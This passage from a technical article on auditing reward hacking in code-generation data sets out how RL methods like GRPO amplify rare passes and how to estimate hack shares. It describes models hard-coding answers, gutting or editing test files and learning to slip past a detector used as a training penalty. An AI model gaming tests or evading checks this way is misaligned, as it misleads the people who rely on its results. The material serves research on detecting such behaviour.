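These rates may not hold for other data. In most coding tasks, the problem statement and the tests are separate, but here the checker is the only statement of the problem, so every model has to read it. The prompt also told models to respond only with code, which left them little room to say that a puzzle was impossible. The team counted exploits with a program that looks for suspicious code. The program made no mistakes on 70 exploits and 26 clean answers, but the team had refined it on hand-labelled examples, so its accuracy on new answers is less certain.

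How the team chose the puzzles may have contributed to the cheating. A small fraction of the 250 were unsolvable. Under its original rules, ACES would have discarded an unsolvable puzzle unless some attempt passed, so some may have got in through exploits. At least one puzzle had a checker that used random numbers, much as Pourcel and colleagues had feared. Another required a limit that at least five million paths through a network would meet, although the network had only 1,024 paths. DeepSeek-R1 detected this, changed the network and solved the altered puzzle. The published rates combine all 250 puzzles, so they don't show how much of the cheating occurred on the unsolvable ones.

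### Rare passes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can favour rare passes even if nobody selects hard problems. A common method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), draws a group of samples, often 8 or 16, for each problem and compares each sample's reward with the group's average. Training then makes samples above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the samples fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. Some training recipes drop these groups for that reason.

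Dropping groups with no passing samples does not remove rare hacks. On an unsolvable problem where the chance of a hack per sample, h, is 0.1%, a group of 16 contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time. The recipe keeps those groups and drops the other 98.4%. For the 100 problems in the illustration, about 79% of the passes in the remaining groups would be hacks.

In its original form, GRPO also gives these passes a large weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a fraction p of the group passes, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each passing sample then gets a weight of

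(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Passes in the group | Weight of each pass | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

A lone pass counts 3.9 times as much as a pass on a problem that the model solves half the time. This is useful if the lone pass is an honest solution, but a hack gets the same weight. The difference is smaller when counting whole groups, because eight passes with a weight of 1 add up to more than a single pass with a weight of 3.9.

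Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, including those that Zhang and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues used. In these versions, a lone pass counts 1.9 times as much as a pass in an evenly split group.

Hübotter and colleagues point out that a model trained on pass-or-fail rewards gets no signal from a problem until it first passes. If that first pass is a hack, cheating is the first thing the model learns from the problem.

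In the SWE-Gym runs, the flawed tasks that got through this selection were mostly ones the model sometimes solved. Flawed tasks it never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of those with both passes and failures, the only groups the model learns from. Flawed tasks it sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of these useful groups. Dropping the never-solved tasks in advance would therefore have removed 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the useful groups on flawed tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found no clear gain on new tasks.

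On moto-5137, a never-solved task, the model learned from a rare pass to do more than the issue asked, though the pass wasn't an exploit. The issue asks for a change to one function, but the tests also require the same change to a second function that the issue never mentions. Over five groups of eight samples, 30 samples failed only the test of the second function. Only one sample changed the second function too, and no other sample earned a reward.

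### Hard problems in research on hacking

Researchers who want to study hacking sometimes choose hard problems because honest solutions would otherwise crowd out the hacks. In an informal experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems using GRPO with groups of 16. They found that the problems had to be difficult enough for hacking to appear within a reasonable number of steps. Before training, the model tried the exploit in only 0.09% of samples, about once in every four batches of 256. The model usually took 80 to 100 batches to discover the exploit and start using it regularly.

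Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on 1,461 hard competition problems with a checker that had known weaknesses. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the pass rate rose during training for all four models. The pass rate on a stricter checker that blocked those exploits stayed near zero, so almost all of the improvement came from exploiting the weaknesses.

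The same researchers then set up chains of models in which each model received the previous one's passing programs as references. They left any hacks in, so the programs resembled a small accepted set. Only the first model in the chain had learned to cheat during training. With the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks along the chain. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran chains using only problems that the model in question solved honestly at most half the time. On those problems, hacking persisted in several chains after the first model was no longer in the chain, and in some it increased.

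They measured difficulty with the stricter checker and used the weaker one to choose which programs to keep. Someone collecting samples can do the same by leaving some tests out of the filter and using them only to estimate how hard each problem is. This makes it easy to spot a problem where one program in 1,000 passes the filter but none pass the separate tests.

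## Auditing a collected set

A collector can estimate the hack share of an accepted set by labelling a few hundred of its samples, as long as enough of them come from hard problems. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as a hack.
2. Group the accepted samples by the pass rate of the problem they came from.
3. Draw a random audit sample from each group.
4. Label each sample in it as a hack or not.
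5. Correct the share in each group for labelling errors.
6. Weight the groups by their size and add them up.

### Deciding what counts

An audit starts by defining a reward hack, because the definition can change the count several times over. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B worked on competition problems. It counted every run whose final files show a shortcut, such as a hard-coded answer or a weakened test, and separately counted only the shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. In the part of the test data where the model could edit the tests, the first count is 2,478 and the second is 333. The hack share should use the second count, because attempts that fail the visible tests never enter the accepted set.

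The opposite mistake is to count every false positive as a hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems that each have a deliberately exploitable checker and a secure one. EleutherAI treated a program that passed the first and failed the second as a hack, but many of these programs were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

Borderline cases need written rules too. GPT-5.4 made most of the labels in the *HACKTRACE* data, and a human reader who checked 305 labels disagreed with nine. In five of the nine, the model had edited the test file and the reader didn't consider the edit a shortcut.

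### Why the groups matter

Suppose 500 of 10,000 accepted samples come from problems with pass rates below 1%. A random audit of 200 samples will contain about 10 of them. If 5 of those 10 are hacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hacks in that group runs from 19% to 81%. If the audit instead covers 80 samples from the group and finds 40 hacks, the interval runs from 39% to 61%.

Here is an invented audit, also of 200 samples, that draws from each group separately:

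| Pass rate of the problem | Accepted samples | Audited | Hacks found | Estimated hacks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | 8,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 20% | 1,500 | 60 | 1 | 25 |
| Under 1% | 500 | 80 | 40 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 41 | 275 |

The estimated hack share is 275 in 10,000, or 2.75%. Dividing the 41 hacks by the 200 audited samples would give 20.5%, which is far too high because the audit deliberately oversamples the hard problems.

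To form the groups, the collector must have recorded how many samples each problem received and how many passed, including samples that are no longer in the set. If sampling stopped at the first pass, the number of attempts can stand in for the pass rate. Rough figures are good enough. Because the weights are the actual group sizes, putting a problem in the wrong group makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it.

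Within a group, the auditor should pick samples at random rather than read every sample from a few problems, because hacks can be concentrated in very few problems. Of the 333 successful hacks in the *HACKTRACE* example, 80% came from three of the 190 problems. An auditor who picked 20 of the 190 at random would have had a 71% chance of missing all three.

### When an audit finds no hacks

The easy group in the table had no hacks among 60 samples, but the true share of hacks may still be above zero. If the share is x, the chance that m random samples contain no hacks is (1 − x)^m, which falls to 5% when x is about 3/m. So if an audit of m samples finds no hacks, the share is below about 3/m with 95% confidence.

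Jiang and colleagues' data happens to include a test of this rule. They first told the model only that it couldn't change the tests, and they saw no cheating in 160 runs, so the rule puts the rate below 1.9%. They later judged 4,000 runs with a similar prompt and found 37 shortcuts, or 0.9%.

For the easy group, the limit is 3/60, or 5%, which would mean 400 hacks among its 8,000 samples. That is more than the estimate for the other two groups combined. To lower the limit to 80 hacks, an auditor would have to read 300 samples and find no hacks. An auditor who wants a guarantee for the whole set may therefore have to do most of the reading in the group where hacks are rarest. A separate estimate of the hack rate, h, can reduce this reading. If h is 0.1%, the hack share on a problem with a pass rate above 20% is at most 0.5%.

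The upper limit is about 4.7/m if the audit finds one hack and about 6.3/m if it finds two. All these limits assume that every hack in the audit is labeled correctly. If only 80% are, the limit for an audit that finds no hacks rises from 3/m to 3.75/m.

### What each way of labelling misses

**Extended tests.** A collector can easily run extra tests on the whole set, but a failure doesn't show whether the program is a hack or an honest mistake. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues classified seven as hacks, three as heuristics and four as honest. Of the four honest programs, three were too slow and one missed an edge case, and each failed only one held-out test.

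Some bad programs also pass the held-out tests. On sound problems, three of Claude's heuristic programs passed every test. On flawed problems, the published percentages imply that three of the eight hacks that passed the visible tests also passed the held-out ones. A hack can pass both sets when it solves the problem in general and hard-codes only the faulty case.

**Pattern detectors** are programs that look for signs of a hack, such as expected outputs copied into the code. Each pattern catches only the kind of hack it was written for. Jiang and colleagues tried features that describe changes to the test file. When the model could edit the tests, these features ranked a shortcut above an honest run on the same problem 98.8% of the time. When it couldn't, they did no better than chance. Features that look for copied inputs and outputs scored 97.8% when the tests were read-only but 61.4%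 when they were editable.

Patterns also flag harmless behaviour. Gabor and colleagues' check for changed test files flagged correct solutions from Gemini because the model had deleted the test script after passing the tests.

**Model judges.** What a judge misses depends on the kind of hack and on what the judge can see. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B directly whether each submission took a shortcut. They compared its answers with several trained detectors, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of honest runs. The table shows the percentage of shortcuts that each one caught:

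| Detector | All runs with editable tests | Passing runs with read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 66% | 94% |
| Both sets of code patterns | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 6% | 99% |
| Code patterns and the model's internal activations | 98% | 100% |

The judge recognized hard-coded answers but missed nearly all the test tampering. The results for code patterns may look somewhat better than they should, because the model that produced the labels had also seen the comparison of the test files. The best detector needs the numbers the model computed while writing the samples, so it can't be used if the collector saved only the text.

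*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) compared six off-the-shelf models as judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. The four stronger judges with results on all six datasets classified at least 98% of the reward-tampering cases correctly, but only 79 to 92% of the cases that included hard-coding and altered tests.

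The same four judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long runs with tools than on the other four datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The two datasets also differed from the others in their tasks and in how people had labelled them, so length may not be the cause. Even so, an auditor of agent runs shouldn't rely on a judge's accuracy as measured on short programs.

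A judge should also have the tests. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged solutions from the problem and the final program, without the test cases, and both hacks it missed were on a problem with a wrong test.

**Human reading.** A careful reader can weigh all of this evidence, but only for the samples selected for reading. Jiang and colleagues originally skipped solutions shorter than 20 characters when choosing runs for GPT-5.4 to judge. This left out 84 passing runs that were just a print statement, all hard-coded. A random sample of 1,000 other unjudged runs contained 104 shortcuts, nearly all of which had emptied or gutted the test file. However an audit selects suspicious samples, it also needs some random ones from the rest.

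The auditor should also not rely on a detector that the collector already used for filtering or training. When Jiang and colleagues used the word-frequency detector to penalize hacks during reinforcement learning, the model learned to write hacks that the detector missed. By step 240, the detector scored 339 of 344 hacks below one half. Another detector, not used in that training, still caught 96%.

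### Correcting for an imperfect detector

If a detector labels the audit sample, its errors change the estimated share in a predictable way. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of hacks that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of other samples that it flags. If the true hack share is x, then:

flagged share = sensitivity × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives the correction:

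hack share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of the samples, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The corrected share is (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9.3%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges.

The two error rates come from a calibration set, which contains samples that a careful reader has labelled and the detector has scored. A small calibration set can make the result nearly useless. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from 5 flags among 100 honest samples, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, and the corrected share would then range from 13% down to about 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way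 to allocate the calibration labels to shorten the interval.

The correction can even produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates on a film dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

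A low flag rate is not reassuring if the detector misses most hacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges on customer transactions, gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of about 20%. If that judge flags 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, it should have flagged about 50%.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in the calibration set and the audited set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated a judge on 164 pairs of peer-review comments and applied the result to 65,704 pairs, including a type missing from the calibration set. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". For code, the assumption is doubtful even across groups within the same set, since hard problems may have different kinds of hacks and more unusual honest programs than easy ones. The safest approach is to calibrate and correct each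 group separately.

With enough human labels, an auditor can avoid the two error rates altogether. One method, called PPI++, starts from the share of hacks that people found in a random audit sample and adjusts it using the detector's flags:

hack share = human share in the audit + λ × (flagged share in the whole set − flagged share in the audit)

Suppose readers find that 10% of the audited samples are hacks, and the detector flags 14% of those samples but 12% of the whole set. The audited samples then probably contain a slightly higher share of hacks than the whole set. Setting λ = 1 subtracts the full two-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 8%. In practice, the auditor chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to zero when the detector is poor.

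### When most flags are false alarms

The correction works on totals and doesn't show which of the flagged samples are hacks. That depends on how common hacks are, for the same reason that most positive tests for a rare disease can be wrong. With the same detector as before (80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms), three groups with different hack shares give:

| Hack share before checking | Flagged | Flags that are hacks | Hack share after deleting flagged samples |
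|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 17% |

On easy problems, deleting every flagged sample would discard about 30 good samples for each hack removed. On hard problems, nearly all the deleted samples would be hacks, but hacks would still make up 17% of the samples that remain.

METR's figures for GPT-5 show the same effect at realistic rates. About 2.3% of runs were hacks, and Gabor and colleagues report that METR's detection missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other runs. In 789 runs, those rates would produce about 15 correct flags and 35 false ones. Counting every flag as a hack would give a hack rate of 6.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

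### Measuring the hack rate with unpassable problems

An audit gives the hack share, but predicting the effect of a larger sampling budget requires the hack rate, h. If the collector kept every passing sample, h is the estimated number of hacks divided by the total number of samples drawn. For example, if the 500 samples in the hard group above took 250,000 draws to collect, the estimated 250 hacks give an h of 0.1%.

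A collector can also estimate h by planting problems that no honest sample can pass, like those in ImpossibleBench. One way to make such a problem is to take an ordinary one and add a test that contradicts an existing test. The pass rate on these problems is h, so no samples need labeling. Five passes in 5,000 samples give an h of 0.1%. If none pass, the rule of 3/m gives an upper bound of 0.06%. The collector has to remove these problems before training, since every accepted sample from them is a hack.

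A single problem that no honest solution can pass is enough to reveal that something is wrong if a sample passes it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a set of 47 contract-review cases in which one case, by mistake, required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents passed all 47 because they had found files with saved results and copied the expected answers. Without file access, the pass rate was 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. The report comes from one practitioner working with legal documents, but the same check would work for code. A single planted case can't measure the rate of reward hacking, however.

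The planted problems should use the same prompt and file permissions as the real ones, because these can change h a great deal. Jiang and colleagues' original prompt told the model to pass "by any means necessary" and said that recognizing the example inputs was acceptable. When the tests were read-only, about 22% of runs took a shortcut with this prompt, compared with 0.9% after those sentences were removed. When the model could edit the tests, removing the sentences did not lower the rate, which was 16.3% before and 19.5% after.

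Even when set up correctly, planted problems only measure the hack rate on unpassable problems. In *EvilGenie*, agents hacked far more often on flawed problems than on sound ones, so the rate from planted problems may be much too high for hard but sound problems. It better estimates the rate on flawed problems that the collector hasn't found yet. Contradictory tests are a safer way to make a problem unpassable than an answer that is merely hard to guess, since a model may remember the expected output from training.

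### Importance sampling for very rare hacks

At a hack rate of 0.1%, 3,000 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one hack. If the rate is one in a million, it takes 3 million samples to have the same chance. *Importance sampling* tries to avoid needing so many samples by making hacks more common, then correcting the estimated rate for that change.

EleutherAI tested a version for models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let this copy reason about the problems. They took the first few words of its reasoning, gave them to the original model as the start of its own, and let it finish. Each opening y has a probability q(y) of coming from the copy and p(y) of coming from the original model. After m attempts, the estimate for a problem is:

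h ≈ (1/m) × the sum of p(y) / q(y) over the attempts that ended in a hack

If the copy writes an opening 10,000 times as often as the original model does, each hack that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack. The resulting estimate is correct on average, as long as the copy can produce every opening that the original can. With a limited number of attempts, however, the copy may miss the openings that matter most, and the estimate is then too low.

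To check it, EleutherAI gradually fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on exploits and estimated its hack rate at several points. The researchers also counted hacks directly, with 64 samples per problem at the earlier points:

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
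| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

(The estimate can exceed 100% because it is an average of weights, which can be greater than 1.)

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 100,000 times too low. It came within a factor of ten only once hacks were common enough to count directly. The method assumes that a model reasons about cheating before it cheats, but most early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that happened to lead to exploitative code. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the hacks contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". The early estimates were also based on only one to ten successful hacks.

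A very low estimate from this method is therefore no evidence that h is low, and a collector shouldn't use it to calculate a hack share. The change in the estimate over training was more informative. From the first few checkpoints, it separated the six cases in which hacking later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to distinguish from the six.

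## Shares that have been measured

Few studies report the share of test-passing programs that are wrong, and most of them count every false positive, not only exploits. Their results range from under 1% to almost 90%, depending on the model, the tests and the difficulty of the problems.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming competitions, reports some of the earliest figures. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown by difficulty. The table lists their results alongside those of the SWE-Gym audit and two of the earlier studies of exploits.

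| Study | Samples from | Problems | Counted as wrong | Share of passes | By difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Three coding agents | 145 sound programming problems | Exploits | 0.7% | No |
| ACES team | gpt-oss-120b | Puzzles chosen for being hard | Exploits | Over 10% | No |
| Li and colleagues | AlphaCode (1 billion parameters) | HumanEval | All false positives | 30% | No |
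| Li and colleagues | Same model | APPS | All false positives, except slow programs | 60% | No |
| Li and colleagues | Same model | CodeContests, original tests | Same | 62% | No |
| Li and colleagues | Same model | CodeContests, more tests | Same | 4% | No |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1,253 competition problems, older tests | All false positives, including slow programs | 39% | 4% to 82% |
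| He and colleagues | Same model | Same problems, newer tests | Same | 21% | 5% to 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 432 software tasks | Patches that break working code | 26% | 19% to 36% |

Only the first two rows count exploits, and neither study splits them by difficulty. The 0.7% is imprecise because it is based on two hacks. All the other rows, like the rise that Stroebl and colleagues measured on HumanEval, mix exploits with honest mistakes.

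The studies also differ in which passing samples they count. Li and colleagues read one program per problem, He and colleagues counted every program that passed, and Zhang and colleagues counted each distinct patch once. Taking one passing sample per problem would usually give the highest share of reward hacks on the same samples.

### The AlphaCode estimates

For each dataset, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that their model had solved and read one passing program for each. On CodeContests, the dataset they were building, 31 of the 50 programs were wrong. With so few programs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 75%.

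They then made more tests by changing existing inputs at random, for instance by adding one to a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This raised the average from about 12 tests per problem to about 204. They also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. After both changes, 2 of 50 programs were wrong, or 4% (plausibly 0.5% to 14%).

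Another 42% of the programs gave correct answers but were too slow for the limits in the problem statement. Counting them as wrong raises the share of wrong programs from 4% to 46%, and a collector who wants efficient programs should do so. But being slow doesn't make a program a hack, because it can still be an honest attempt at the task.

Li and colleagues drew a million samples per problem on CodeContests, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. They remark that fewer samples and simpler problems both tend to lower the false positive rate, an early statement of the pattern that the arithmetic predicts when one keeps a single sample per problem. They did not test this, and their figures can't confirm it because the datasets' tests also differed. APPS and the original CodeContests had almost the same false positive rate, even though CodeContests had a hundred times as many samples per problem.

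The number of tests is a poor guide to how strict they are. APPS had 21 tests per problem and a false positive rate of 60%, while HumanEval had about 8 tests and a rate of 30%. Many tests may check nearly the same thing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*. They ran 64 programs per problem on the same inputs and favoured those whose outputs matched the majority. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than 64 random ones. They then trained a model to search for inputs on which two programs give different outputs, and report that it can expose wrong programs that a benchmark's fixed tests accept.

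### Competition problems by difficulty

He and colleagues used problems from two competition sites, Codeforces and AtCoder. Three models each wrote ten programs per problem. To find out which programs were really correct, the researchers submitted them to Codeforces or ran AtCoder's official tests. They could then see how many wrong programs got past the tests in TACO and CodeContests, two older public datasets, and past the tests in HardTests, their own. (For AtCoder problems, they recreated the CodeContests method themselves.)

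They took difficulty levels from Luogu, another programming site, where level 1 is for beginners and level 7 is for national olympiads. The table gives the percentage of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus the precision they report:

| Samples from | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 4% | 24% | 46% | 82% |
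| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 7% | 36% | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 0.2% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 0.5% | 5% | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 0.8% | 3% | 6% | 18% |

The share rises with difficulty in every row. On the hardest problems, the stricter HardTests roughly halve it, but it is still about nine times the share on the easiest problems for Qwen and about 22 times for GPT-4o. A stronger model also lowers the share a lot. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's passing programs were wrong less often with the TACO tests than Qwen's were with HardTests.

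The figures for Qwen on the hardest problems are rough. The three sets of tests passed 90%, 100% and 95% of its correct programs at that level, which would fit a total of only about 20 correct programs.

The overall figures of 39% and 21% in the first table are simple averages of the four levels. Keeping every pass would probably give a lower share.

An example from He and colleagues shows how a wrong program can pass. The problem is to add up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A simple program walks the whole path from each point and adds up the lengths. Paths in random trees are short, so the program runs fast and passes random tests. If all the points form a single chain, the average path is half as long as the chain and the program takes far too long, so only a test that includes a long chain would catch it.

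To catch such programs, GPT-4o wrote three kinds of test inputs. It wrote some inputs directly, then wrote programs that generate random ones, and finally described plausible wrong solutions and wrote programs that generate inputs to break them. Up to eight human solutions supplied the expected outputs, which the researchers kept only where solutions agreed. The cost was about 23 cents per problem. For the Qwen model, each addition changed the share of wrong programs as follows:

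| Test inputs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly by GPT-4o | 12% | 56% | 71% | 92% |
| Plus generated inputs | 5% | 47% | 37% | 52% |
| Plus inputs aimed at wrong solutions | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |

Asking a language model to write the inputs directly, an approach similar to many existing methods, gave the worst results here. At level 2, nearly all the improvement came from the inputs aimed at wrong solutions.

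The new tests helped less with programs written by people. On a separate set of 800 Codeforces problems, 36% of the passing programs at level 4 and above were wrong with HardTests, compared with 38% with TACO. On easier problems, the TACO tests gave lower shares of wrong programs than HardTests did. But they rejected 19% of the correct human programs, compared with 7% for HardTests. He and colleagues think that the new tests help most with weak models because less skilled programmers more often write programs that are correct but too slow. Of the wrong programs, 30% of the models' and 15% of people's failed because they were too slow.

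### How often a wrong program passes

The share of hacks can be high because the tests are weak or because correct programs are rare. To separate the two, an auditor needs the chance that a wrong program passes, f in the formula for precision. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured f for each problem in CodeContests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They wanted to reward models for writing fast programs, so they first had to make sure the tests would reject wrong ones.

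They took a random 300 problems from a pool they had already checked and managed to generate new tests for 257 of them. A model wrote programs that produce inputs, and human solutions supplied the outputs. They then ran submissions that people had made in competitions and that the dataset labels as incorrect:

| | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean f | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median f | 0.60% | 0.00% |
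| Problems with f above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Problems with f above 10% | 60 | 17 |
| Problems with f above 20% | 43 | 8 |

Most problems had good tests, but the tests for nearly a third let through more than 5% of wrong submissions, which an average over the whole dataset would hide. The added tests also lowered the average pass rate of supposedly correct submissions from almost 100% to 90%. Some of the failing submissions had real bugs, while others failed because a new test was invalid or too slow. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed suspect tests and whole problems before using the data.

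The mean f is not a share of passing programs. To get the share, we also need to know how many correct programs there are. Chambon and colleagues list both counts for the ten problems where the new tests helped most. Here is the conversion for four of them:

| Problem | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | f, original tests | Wrong among passes, original tests | Wrong among passes, added tests |
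|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train/395 | 173 | 7,627 | 71% | 97% | 91% |
| train/921 | 180 | 3,381 | 65% | 92% | 84% |
| train/814 | 179 | 1,753 | 62% | 86% | 40% |
| train/293 | 192 | 1,233 | 53% | 77% | 24% |

On train/293, the added tests cut f from 53% to 5%, but a quarter of the passing submissions are still wrong because wrong submissions outnumber correct ones by more than six to one. If a model solved this problem once in a thousand tries and its wrong programs passed as often as people's wrong submissions do, 98% of its passing programs would be wrong even with the added tests.

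These are some of the worst problems in the sample, so they aren't typical. The shares also apply only to the submissions left in this dataset after the team removed supposedly correct programs that failed when run again. Many of the wrong submissions that pass are probably too slow for the full competition tests. Codeforces doesn't display its longer tests in full, so the dataset is missing many of the large inputs that would catch slow programs.

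For CodeContests, Li and colleagues report 4%, Chambon and colleagues report 8%, and He and colleagues report 89% for Qwen on the hardest problems. These figures measure different things, so quoting any one of them as "the false positive rate of CodeContests" would mislead people. The 4% leaves out slow programs and comes from problems that had passed a check for adequate tests. The 8% is a fraction of all wrong submissions, most of which fail the tests. The 89% includes slow programs and comes from a weak model on problems it rarely solves.

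### Software tasks in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues found no comparable rise on software tasks. Qwen3.5-9B made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks whose tests the researchers had already checked to see whether they rejected correct fixes. At least one attempt passed on 432 of these tasks, giving 1,854 distinct passing patches.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then labelled each patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They could see the issue, related code and the patch, but not the developers' fix or the tests. A model that called a patch incorrect also had to write scripts to demonstrate the fault. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as a false positive only if both models called it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch.

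One such patch, for pandas, passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. The rule misses patches that fix only part of the issue without breaking anything, so it probably undercounts. How much it undercounts is hard to say, because the two models often disagreed:

| Rule for counting a patch as wrong | Patches | Share of 1,854 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT calls it incorrect | 1,088 | 59% |
| Claude calls it incorrect | 705 | 38% |
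| Both call it incorrect | 656 | 35% |
| Both call it incorrect and a script confirms it | 484 | 26% |

The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the strictest rule, 26.1% of patches are false positives. Another 37.3% are undetermined, meaning they don't meet this rule but at least one model did not call them correct. If all the undetermined patches were wrong, the share of false positives would be 63%.

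Two of the researchers also checked a few patches by hand without seeing the labels. Of 15 that the rule counted as false positives, one researcher judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. Of 15 that both models called correct, each researcher judged one incorrect. Applying these rates to the whole set gives a share of about 20% if all the undetermined patches are correct, and about 61% if they are all wrong. The published 26% is near the bottom of that range and fairly close to the one in five that Yu and colleagues found for leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

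Zhang and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many of the eight attempts passed. The share of false positives was between 19% and 36% in every group, so it was not much higher for tasks with one pass than for tasks with seven. This is the best evidence so far against a steep rise, but the method could have hidden one. If the models wrongly flagged some correct patches at every level of difficulty, that would have raised the measured share on easy tasks, where actual false positives might be rare. The undetermined patches, which the published breakdown leaves out, could also be more common on hard tasks.

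Counting identical patches only once could also have raised the share. Correct fixes to a small bug may be identical more often than wrong ones. If so, the share among all passing attempts would be lower than 26%, especially on easy tasks.

The share of false positives also varied widely between tasks, even though the averages were similar. About half of the 432 tasks had no confirmed false positives. On one task from the pydantic library, five of the seven different passing patches were false positives, and on dozens of other tasks all of them were.

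This made the tests hard to repair. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts into new tests, but kept a test only if it accepted both the developers' fix and at least one of the model's passing patches that was not a false positive. That left 493 new tests for 143 tasks, and none for 81 tasks with known false positives. The new tests rejected 264 of the 484 false positives, or 55%. Of 300 passing patches from later training runs, labelled the same way, 29% were false positives, and the new tests rejected only a quarter of those. An auditor who checks added tests only against the incorrect samples used to write them will overestimate how much they help.

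### Why the share rises in one study and not in the other

A flat share means that wrong passes become rarer in proportion to correct ones. Suppose that 26% of passes are wrong on every SWE-Gym task. Wrong passes then make up 23% of all attempts on tasks that the model passes seven times out of eight, and 3% on tasks that it passes once in eight.

A constant f would give a very different result. If the tests always passed 3.6% of wrong patches, the rate needed for a share of 26% on the hardest of these tasks, the share on the easiest would be only 0.5%. For the share to be 26% on the easiest tasks too, the tests would have to pass about 65% of wrong patches. So a wrong patch must be much more likely to pass on an easy task than on a hard one.

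The likely explanation is that these false positives are almost correct, like the median function that fails only on even-length lists, and so become rarer along with correct patches. This is inferred from the published shares, which Zhang and colleagues did not try to explain.

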